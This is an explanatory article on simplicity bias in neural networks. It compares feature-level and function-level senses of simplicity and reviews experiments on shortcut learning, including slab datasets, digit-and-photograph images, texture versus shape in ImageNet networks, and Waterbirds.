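# Simple features and simple functions: two senses of simplicity bias in neural networks

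## What are the two senses of simplicity?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to settle on simple solutions when more complicated ones would fit the same data. Researchers use the term for two claims. The first is that a trained network relies on the simplest input feature that predicts the right answer, such as an object's colour, and neglects more complex ones, such as its shape. The second is that a network's input-output function as a whole tends to have a short description compared with the other functions the same network could compute. Researchers usually use the first claim to explain why networks fail in unfamiliar conditions, and the second to explain why they do well in familiar ones.

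### Classifiers, features and test conditions

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cow". A neural network computes this function through layers of simple arithmetic, and the result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. The network labels some training examples, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels, and an optimiser adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Repeating this step many times is called gradient descent. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of the data at each step.

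Neural networks often get every training example right by the end of training. A function that does so is called an interpolant. A finite training set typically has many interpolants, which give different outputs on inputs outside the set. Standard test examples come from the same distribution as the training set, so test and training inputs differ only by chance. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different distribution, such as X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data, or photos of cows on a beach when the training photos showed cows in fields.

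A feature is a property that can be computed from the input and can help predict the label. Its predictive power is the accuracy of the best classifier that uses only that feature. This definition is loose, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field lacks a general and rigorous one, which is why many experiments use artificial images with features that the experimenters added by hand.

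A core feature still predicts the label in the conditions one cares about after training, whereas a shortcut predicts it on the training distribution but fails in those later conditions. "Shortcut" can also mean a rule built on such a feature, and many papers use "spurious feature" to mean much the same thing. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. Colour is a core feature for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, but a poor one for telling tomatoes from fire engines. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictive power from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the raw input. In one of their examples, image networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, classify mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. Such a network may mislabel a hairless cat because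 its wrinkled skin resembles an elephant's.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "shortcut learning", though the word "shortcut" was already in use. The paper grouped together failures that researchers had studied separately, under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic).

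"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution. Shortcuts work on those examples but fail out of distribution, and the intended solution works on both. In the paper's demonstration, a small fully connected network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut, so the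 architecture matters as well as the data.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from cases like this that networks always learn the easiest solution. This claim is informative only if we can tell which solution is easiest without first looking at what the network learned. They leave open how to measure ease, but they say it depends jointly on the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser.

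### Kolmogorov complexity

One candidate for an independent measure comes from the theory of computation. Take two strings of eighteen bits:

```
010101010101010101
011001011010110101
```

The instruction "print 01 nine times" produces the first string. The second string, an example from *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), has no obvious pattern, so the natural way to produce it is to write it out in full. The saving from a pattern is tiny at eighteen bits, but it grows with the length of the string. The description "01, n times" grows only with the logarithm of n, because that is the space needed to write n down, whereas a patternless string needs a program about as long as itself.

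The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and p ranges over the programs that print x and then halt. Most strings are complex because there are too few short programs to print them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

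No program can compute K for every string. The obvious method would run every program shorter than the best one known and check whether any prints x. Some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify them all (this is the halting problem), so the search can never rule out that a program still running will eventually print x. As *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains, one can only approximate K from above, because the length of each program that prints x is an upper bound that a longer search may lower. Experiments therefore use proxies, such as a string's compressed size.

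K also depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. A program written for one universal computer runs on another with a translator in front of it, and the translator's length does not depend on x. The constant becomes negligible for long strings, but it can outweigh any difference in complexity between short ones, because this result puts no limit on its size. A claim that one eighteen-bit string is simpler than another therefore means little unless it specifies the language.

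Kolmogorov complexity also applies to functions, because a function can be written as a string. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs has 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and listing its outputs for them in counting order gives a string of 128 bits. The function that copies its last input gives 01 repeated 64 times, and the function that copies its first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. Both are simple in Kolmogorov's sense, but a function whose outputs come from 128 coin tosses almost certainly is not.

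### A toy case with two bits

Suppose every object has a colour bit c (1 for red, 0 for blue) and a shape bit s (1 for square, 0 for circle). The training set holds only red squares, with label 1, and blue circles, with label 0, so c = s throughout. There are sixteen functions of two bits. Training settles two of the four outputs, and four functions fit:

| c | s | Seen in training? | Rule "c" | Rule "s" | Rule "c and s" | Rule "c or s" |
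|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rules differ only on red circles and blue squares, and no amount of extra training data of the same kind would distinguish them. If shape is the core feature, on a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of object, rule "s" scores 100%, the two combined rules each score 75%, and the colour rule scores 50%, which is chance level.

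*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with this structure on images. In the "diagonal" training sets, several features, such as colour, shape and size, always match the label. The off-diagonal test images, where the features disagree, show which one the network has used.

Given the two bits, the rules "label = c" and "label = s" are equally short, because swapping the names of the inputs turns one into the other. The two combined rules need one more operation. A preference for short programs that take these bits as input might therefore favour a single feature over a combination, but it gives no reason to expect colour rather than shape.

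A network, however, receives pixels. A complete program for the colour rule has to read c from the image before outputting it, and a program for the shape rule has to read s. Any difference in simplicity between the two must come from this reading step. Reading colour seems simple, because the program can average the colour values over the object and compare the result with a threshold. Reading shape requires detecting corners or outlines whatever the object's position and size. Programs for the combined rules have to read both colour and shape.

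Scimeca and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network at various widths to find the smallest version that could learn each feature's labels with under 1% training error. Colour required about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation required more than 273,000, and no network in their range learned it. These parameter counts are a proxy for program length, and they depend on the architecture as well as the feature. On a computer with a shape detector among its basic instructions, shape could require a shorter program than colour. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) likewise note in a footnote to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the length of a model's description depends on the prior knowledge in the learner's primitives.

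### The two biases side by side

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) criticised earlier work for leaving "simple" vague and made the feature-level claim precise. Their example is a classifier that separates white swans from bears. Colour distinguishes most of them with a nearly straight boundary but fails on polar bears, while shape is more accurate but needs a more complicated boundary. They define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that achieves the best accuracy available from that feature. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie above some value and all negative ones below it, but four are needed if positives and negatives alternate in five bands. Feature-level simplicity bias is the tendency of a trained network to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect more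 complex ones. In their experiments, networks sometimes ignored the more complex ones entirely.

Other papers on features measure simplicity differently. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) describes the bias as favouring features that take less computation to extract, and finds that the simple features in a vision model often resemble detectors of lines or of colours, such as those of grass or sky. Hermann and colleagues count an object's size in the image towards availability, although a large square is no simpler to describe than a small one.

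Function-level simplicity bias, by contrast, is the tendency of neural networks to express whole functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, K. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. When the weights are drawn at random, each function f has some probability P(f) of coming up; this distribution is the prior over functions. They sampled weights for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, which can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and counted how often each function came up. The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a compression-based proxy for K, in line with an upper bound on P(f) that falls exponentially as complexity rises. This experiment involves no training. To extend the result to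 trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD samples roughly evenly from the weight settings that fit the data.

| | Feature-level simplicity bias | Function-level simplicity bias |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as simple | one feature of the input | the whole input-output function |
| Usual measure | pieces in the decision boundary, or ease of extraction | Kolmogorov complexity, through a proxy such as Lempel-Ziv |
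| Compared with | the other predictive features in the same input | every other function the network can express |
| State of the network | after training | random weights; trained networks by a further assumption |

The row on comparisons matters most for the toy case. The colour rule and the shape rule are both extremely simple compared with all the possible ways of labelling a large collection of images, nearly all of which are noise. A network that learned only shape would therefore violate the feature-level claim but still be a good example of the function-level one.

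Writers often treat the two senses as one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, defines "shortcut bias" and "simplicity bias" together as a preference for simpler cues, and uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure the cues. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) is about whole functions, but it mentions shortcut learning as a case where the bias does harm. Scimeca and colleagues explicitly argue that the two are connected. They say that simple functions fill more of the space of weights, so solutions that use simple cues do too.

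Marty and colleagues cite work on both senses as evidence of a single bias, and they try to derive the choice of feature from description length. They use a two-part version, which adds the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to state the labels given that model. A label to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If shape always matches the label in 1,000 training examples and colour matches it in 90% of them, a colour model that assigns probability 0.9 to its answers leaves about 469 bits of labels to state, and a shape model leaves almost none. The shape model therefore gives the shorter total if stating it takes fewer than about 469 bits more than stating the colour model. With 10,000 examples, this limit is ten times as large. In the two-bit case, colour and shape both predict every training label, so the second part is zero for either rule however many examples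 there are. The totals then differ only in the bits needed to state how to read each feature from the pixels.

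## Do networks use only the simplest feature when several would do?

When colour and shape both predict every training label, a network could learn both, and it would then lose less accuracy if one of them later stopped matching the label. Whether networks do this is hard to test with photographs, because nobody can list all the predictive features in a photograph or rank them by simplicity. Shah and colleagues therefore built datasets in which they controlled the features. Their networks used only the simplest feature, even when 249 other features predicted the label equally well.

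### Linear features, slabs and the randomization test

Each example in the synthetic datasets is a list of numbers, 50 by default, and each number is one feature. A linear feature is between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative examples, so one threshold separates the classes. The values of a k-slab feature fall into k bands that alternate between the two classes. In a 3-slab feature, for example, the negatives are in the middle band and the positives are in the two outer bands, so separating them takes two thresholds.

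Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces its decision boundary needs. A linear feature needs one and a k-slab needs k − 1, so a 7-slab needs six. This count depends on the data, not the network, so researchers can rank the features before training and run experiments that could refute the claim that networks learn the easiest solution. The gap between neighbouring bands is 0.2 for every kind of feature, so the linear feature does not separate the classes more widely than the others. A random rotation also mixes the 50 numbers before training, so no single input to the network contains the simple feature by itself.

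To test which features a trained network uses, the experimenters replace one feature's value in each test example with a value drawn at random from that feature's values across the whole dataset. The rest of the example stays the same. The feature's values are still typical of the dataset, but they no longer have any connection with the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance for two equally common classes, the network depended on that feature. If accuracy does not change, the network's answers did not depend on it.

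The test is most informative when run on each feature in turn. With the earlier training set of red squares and blue circles, the colour rule scores 50% when colour is randomized and 100% when shape is randomized. The rule "red and square" scores 75% in both tests, because it misclassifies half of the red squares while the blue circles are all still classified correctly. A network that combined its features would therefore tend to get intermediate scores.

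### One linear feature against 249 slabs

The main synthetic dataset has one linear feature and 49 5-slabs, each of which predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on it and scored them by how well their outputs ranked positive examples above negative ones (1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is random). The score fell to about 0.5 for every network when the linear feature was randomized, but stayed at 1.0 when all 49 slabs were randomized at once. Randomizing the slabs also barely changed the sizes of the outputs, so the networks were about as confident with 49 of the 50 predictive features randomized as with all of them intact.

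A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the linear feature when the data also contained 249 slabs. The result was the same with a single 7-slab.

To test whether the networks could learn the slabs from a training set of this size, the experimenters deleted the linear feature. The same networks then learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples. So the networks could learn the complex features, and the presence of a simpler one stopped them from doing so.

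A linear feature also has a different average value in each class, whereas a slab feature is symmetric and has the same average in both. Networks may therefore favour linear features because they correlate directly with the label, not because they have fewer pieces. Results on a second dataset, with one 5-slab and 49 7-slabs, are evidence against this explanation. Neither kind of slab correlates directly with the label, and the experimenters also matched the variances of the two classes, but the networks again used only the 5-slab. This comparison still does not completely isolate the number of pieces, because a 7-slab also has narrower bands. With the default settings, they are about 0.11 wide, compared with 0.24 for a 5-slab.

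Shah and colleagues got the same result with three optimisers, four activation functions (the nonlinear step between layers), two standard regularization methods, and initial weights from a tenth to ten times their usual size. They also proved a version of it for a network with one hidden layer.

Only changing the network's initial weights had a clear effect. They first trained a network on slabs alone, so that it learned a working solution based on complex features, then introduced a linear feature and resumed training. Networks that started from this solution kept some of their reliance on the slabs but also began to use the linear feature. When they first blended the slab network's weights with an equal or larger share of random weights, the trained network relied only on the linear feature. The bias therefore depends partly on where training begins.

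### Digits joined to photographs

The image version of the experiment uses 50,000 training images. Each has a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset in one half and a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset in the other. Every image in one class pairs a 0 with a car, and every image in the other class pairs a 1 with a truck.

Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on these images. All four classified the test images almost perfectly. Randomizing the digits lowered their ranking scores to between 0.50 and 0.52, but randomizing the photographs left the scores at 1.00. Yet GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell the cars from the trucks without digits. The networks ignored the photographs in the same way with digits 1 and 4 in place of 0 and 1, and with aeroplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks.

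This experiment is the easiest to picture, and later papers often reuse it, but it is less controlled than the synthetic ones in two respects. First, nobody counted the linear pieces that a digit or a photograph requires. The experimenters treat the digits as the counterpart of the linear feature because digits are plainly easier, and Paren (2026) notes in *Sometimes less is more* that the linear-pieces measure is hard to apply outside toy datasets. Second, the two halves don't predict the label quite equally well for these networks. A network that uses the digits gets almost everything right, while one that uses the photographs gets about one image in twenty wrong, so on ordinary test images a network has almost nothing to gain from the photographs.

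A network would be more robust if it used more of the available features. A classifier that used all 50 synthetic features would have a large margin, meaning that an attacker would have to move an input a long way, altering many features at once, to change the answer. A network that uses one feature can fail after a small change to that feature. The experimenters searched for a single small perturbation that would cause errors on as many inputs as possible. For the digit-and-photograph images, 99.3% of the best perturbation they found fell on the digit half. On the synthetic data, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were vulnerable to essentially the same perturbation, as one would expect if they had all learned the same single feature.

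### When the simple feature is the worse predictor

In all these experiments, the simple feature predicts as well as the complex ones on the training distribution, so a network loses no accuracy there by relying on it. The paper's most surprising result comes from a dataset where the simple feature predicts less well than the complex ones.

In one example in ten, the experimenters replaced the linear feature's value with a random one from the gap between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of the label. A classifier that sees only this feature has to guess on those examples and gets half of them wrong, so it can reach at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 features are 7-slabs, and any one of them is enough for 100% accuracy.

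Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 such examples. For each network they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and kept the combination that did best on a separate validation set. Training ran for up to ten million updates. The averages were as follows:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy, linear feature randomized |
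|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98.4% | 94.0% | 49.8% |
| 1 | 200 | 99.8% | 94.9% | 49.8% |
| 1 | 300 | 99.5% | 94.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.9% | 94.5% | 49.8% |
| 2 | 200 | 99.7% | 94.6% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 300 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 49.8% |

Test accuracy was close to the 95% that the linear feature allows, and it dropped to chance when that feature was randomized. The networks did not use the slabs, although any one of the 49 would have given perfect accuracy. The slabs were again learnable, since networks of these sizes reached about 100% when the linear feature was absent, using training settings included in the 180 combinations. The authors add that their search does not rule out that some variant of SGD could find the better solution.

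A network that used only a threshold on the linear feature would get about 95% of the training examples right, but these networks got between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of the ambiguous examples as well. The linear feature carries no information about the labels of those examples, so the networks presumably memorized them by their values on the other 49 features, without learning the slab pattern that would have worked for all of them. "Exclusive reliance on the simplest feature" describes the part of the function that carries over to new data, but it doesn't specify how long a description the whole function needs.

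Stronger weight decay prevented the memorization but did not remove the bias. The networks stayed at 95% accuracy on both training and test data, even after ten million updates, although a better feature was available.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

Two common remedies for unreliable networks had little effect. The first is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several independently trained networks. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on small training sets, where a single network makes many errors. Ensembles did help on a dataset made up entirely of 5-slabs, where single networks reached about 75% test accuracy and ensembles of five and ten networks improved on this by roughly 15% and 20%. All the features in that dataset are equally simple, so different networks happened to rely on different slabs, and the ensemble combined what they had learned.

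They then used a noisy linear feature and 7-slabs, this time with half of the examples in the ambiguous gap, which limits the linear feature to 75% accuracy. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes, and here every member had learned the linear feature and made the same ones.

The second remedy, adversarial training, got networks to use several features, but only the simplest ones. In adversarial training, the algorithm perturbs each input in the most damaging way it can find and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. The test dataset had ten 5-slabs with small gaps between the bands and ten 7-slabs with gaps three times as large. A network that used all twenty could withstand perturbations of size 0.62, while one that used only the 5-slabs could withstand 0.30. Adversarially trained networks with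 1,000 units per layer reached perfect accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.25 by combining several 5-slabs, and randomizing the 7-slabs had no effect on them. At 0.30 or more, where a network would have needed the 7-slabs, the trained networks reached only 50% accuracy, and making them wider did not help.

For the digit-and-photograph images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to between 98% and 99%. The paper concludes that the networks still ignored the photographs, but the accompanying table seems to contain a labelling error. Its last column, labelled as accuracy with randomized photographs, shows about 50%, which would mean that the networks depended on the photographs. The column also shows about 50% for ordinarily trained networks, yet elsewhere in the paper randomizing the photographs does not affect those networks, so the figures probably come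 from randomizing the digits. If so, the figures show that the networks needed the digits, but do not by themselves show that the networks ignored the photographs.

### Features that a network represents but does not use

The randomization test measures what a network's answers depend on. A network might extract an object's shape in its inner layers without using it to answer. That would be a much milder problem, because one could retrain the last layer to use the shape.

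In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied this by decoding. They froze a trained network, recorded its activations for a set of images, and trained a single linear layer to read a given feature from those activations. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and also decoded features from untrained networks with random weights.

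In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Scimeca and colleagues' parameter counts also rank colour ahead of shape. When two features both predicted the label perfectly, training favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. Networks trained with colour and shape as the two predictive features represented colour almost perfectly and shape considerably less well, and those trained with shape and texture favoured shape. In some layers of AlexNet, the less favoured feature became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label. Hermann and Lampinen call this suppression, and it was usually incomplete, as a decoder could often still recover the feature at better than chance.

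When one feature was perfectly predictive and a second matched it only part of the time, the network suppressed the second feature about equally over most of the range of match rates. It represented the second feature slightly better than before training only when the match rate reached 90%.

In a counterpart to the noisy experiment, they used 32-bit strings as inputs. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard feature that depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even (their parity). They fixed the hard feature to match the label 90% of the time and varied how often the easy feature matched it, from 50% to 100%. A small fully connected network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was nearly useless, so it could learn that feature from the 256 training examples. By the time the easy feature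 matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied more on it, although the hard feature was still the better predictor.

Like the experiments of Shah and colleagues, this result shows a simple feature displacing a more accurate complex one. Here, though, reliance shifted gradually to the easy feature as it improved, whereas in the slab experiments it was all or nothing. The hard feature could be reliably decoded from the inner layers only when the network relied on it, and a nonlinear decoder did little better than a linear one. The individual input bits were still decodable with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature without combining it, so in this case a new last layer would not have the computed feature available to use.

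The two papers define simplicity differently. Hermann and Lampinen judge a feature's simplicity by how complex a network must be to extract it and by how well an untrained network already represents it. Unlike the number of linear pieces, their second criterion depends on the architecture, but it has the practical advantage of being applicable to images.

### Further tests and exceptions from 2025 and 2026

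*Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) calls the digit-and-photograph dataset an established benchmark for simplicity bias and uses it to test networks that learn without ordinary labels. A network trained this way on just the complex half, the photographs, reached only 72.6%, so that half can be much less useful to a learner than its perfect match with the label suggests.

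Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used the same images to see whether a network can be made to use more than the digits. The test swaps the digits of the two classes and keeps the labels. This is stricter than randomizing the digits, because a network that relies entirely on them gets every image wrong. After training a four-layer network, Yunis identified the three input directions on which each weight matrix acted most strongly. Yunis then trained a new network from scratch on the same data, with an optimiser that could not use those directions, and repeated the process for several rounds. The later networks began to use the photographs, even though the digits were still present and perfectly predictive. Their training error stayed near zero, but their error on ordinary validation images rose above that of the solution that uses only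 the digits. Training on these data can therefore produce networks that use the photographs.

Experiments with other features provide clearer exceptions to any general rule that networks use only the simplest feature. Paren trained fully connected networks and small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on strings of bits in which each feature is a parity over a hidden half of its own bits. Longer features are harder to learn. In one experiment, an 8-bit feature matched the label 85% of the time, while a second feature varied in length from 6 to 12 bits and in how well it predicted the label, from not at all to perfectly. With at least 80,000 training examples, both architectures always used the more predictive feature, even when it was longer.

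Another of Paren's experiments looks more like the slab results. Five short features each matched the label 60% of the time, and one longer feature always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures fitted about 99.9% of the training set but mostly failed to use the perfect feature once it was 10 bits or longer. When the weak features were only 2 bits long, this failure began at 14 bits. A 16-bit perfect feature on its own was learnable from 8,000 examples. The weak features may have interfered with learning, but they also lengthened the input by up to 30 bits, and a parity may be harder to find in a longer string. Paren attributes the failure to too little data. When every batch contained fresh examples, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often got worse.

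The amount of data cannot fully explain why these findings differ from the noisy slab experiment, where networks missed the slabs even though 40,000 examples were enough to learn them when they were the only feature. A likelier reason is how much the features differ in difficulty. In the first of Paren's experiments, both features are parities of similar length, so neither is easy, whereas a linear feature is about as easy as a feature can be. Marty and colleagues report that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grew. Their description-length account predicts this move when the simple feature sometimes gives the wrong label. The digits never do, so the account predicts no such move for them.

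### How far the result reaches

Most of the slab experiments use fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers. The image experiments use full-sized convolutional networks, but these were trained from scratch on 50,000 small images in two classes. The starting-point experiment suggests that training from scratch matters, since a network that already relied on a complex feature kept some of that reliance.

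The features are also unusually easy to tell apart. In the synthetic data, each one is an independent source of evidence with its own direction in the input, and in the image data, the digit and the photograph share no pixels. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that the usual ways of measuring simplicity bias all depend on carefully controlled datasets. This is especially true of the randomization test, which requires replacing one feature without changing the others. An experimenter can replace a digit and leave the truck beside it untouched, but replacing the shape of a cow in a photograph also changes its texture, its outline against the grass and how much background shows.

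## Does the same happen with natural data and large models?

With natural photographs, researchers can only approximate the randomization test by blending two photographs, pasting an object onto a new background, or degrading one kind of information in the image. Networks trained on natural data do rely on shortcuts in these tests, but it is much harder to show that simplicity is the reason. In the slab experiments, the complex features predicted the label at least as well as the simple one, so a stronger correlation could not explain why the networks relied on the simple one. In natural data, the shortcut usually correlates strongly with the label, so a network with no preference for simplicity would also learn to use it.

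### Texture and shape in ImageNet networks

The best-known example with natural images is the claim that image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made these with style transfer, in which an algorithm redraws one picture with the textures of another. People and four convolutional networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

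Texture also predicts the label well on ImageNet. A network that could only combine evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The patch network reached only 10.0% on the repainted images. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0% and chose the shape on 81% of the blended images, so the same architecture can learn either kind of feature.

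Shape and texture were not equally predictive in either experiment, so the networks may have preferred texture only because it predicts ImageNet labels better. Hermann and Lampinen made the two features equally predictive in artificial images, and their networks favoured shape. Their textures were not natural, but the result is a reason not to assume that texture is the simpler feature.

Since 2025, several papers have questioned whether the networks prefer texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer carries over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, and spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. People in the original study also answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic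 Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds by showing that masking out the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images did.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the score itself because a model that recognizes 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all the ImageNet classes, 4% of the answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, so most matched neither. People also agreed less about what the textures showed (0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about the shapes (0.73).

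Burgert and colleagues replaced the forced choice with a suppression test, in which they degraded one kind of information and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the squares. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images. ViT is a transformer for images, and CLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

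| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more from the fine shuffle than from the smoothing, which is unexpected for a network that relies mainly on texture. But shuffling 36 squares also adds artificial edges and destroys the global outline, so the drop isn't due to the loss of local shape alone. Kim and colleagues add that the test does not fully account for fine-grained texture. The safest reading of the dispute is that older training methods make networks depend on small-scale detail much more than people do, and that newer methods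 reduce this dependence considerably.

The same paper has evidence that the features a network relies on depend on its training data. ResNet-50 networks trained with the same basic procedure depended most on local shape for everyday photographs, more on colour for medical images, and more on texture for aerial and satellite images. Different features are informative in each domain, and the networks' reliance changed accordingly. A fixed ranking of features by simplicity would not by itself produce this pattern.

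### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), allows more control because its images are photographs of birds cut out and pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and in training about 95% of the birds are on the matching background. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is a network's lowest accuracy on any of these four groups.

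Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, further trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of this dataset. They tested each network on images of birds with natural backgrounds and on similar images with plain grey backgrounds.

| Training images | Worst group, natural backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
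|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4%, so the network was following the background in most of the conflicting cases. Yet it classified birds on a grey background almost as well as a network trained only on such images. It had learned to recognize the birds, even though it could have fit every training label using the background alone.

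The network in the bottom row trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not learn from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on natural backgrounds was still only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained on 95% matching backgrounds. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently cause much of the drop in accuracy without any learned shortcut, or the network may already have learned such associations from ImageNet. A low worst-group score is therefore weak evidence of shortcut learning without a comparison like this one.

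Papers often describe the background as the simple feature. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), for example, calls it a simple feature with a large margin, but this is an assumption about the dataset, not a measurement like Scimeca and colleagues' parameter counts. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading feature, and they report similar results. If the network relied on the background only because it was simpler, the two tasks should have given quite different results.

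### Is the complex feature unlearned or outweighed?

As in Hermann and Lampinen's decoding experiments, a network that neglects the core feature may not extract it at all, or may extract it but give it too little weight in the answer. In the second case, retraining only the last layer may be enough to correct the weight, because that layer computes a weighted sum of the features the earlier layers extract.

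Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by freezing every layer except the last and training a new last layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group. They used Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1% of the images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. For the language tasks, they used BERT, a small pretrained language model.

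| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ordinary training | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
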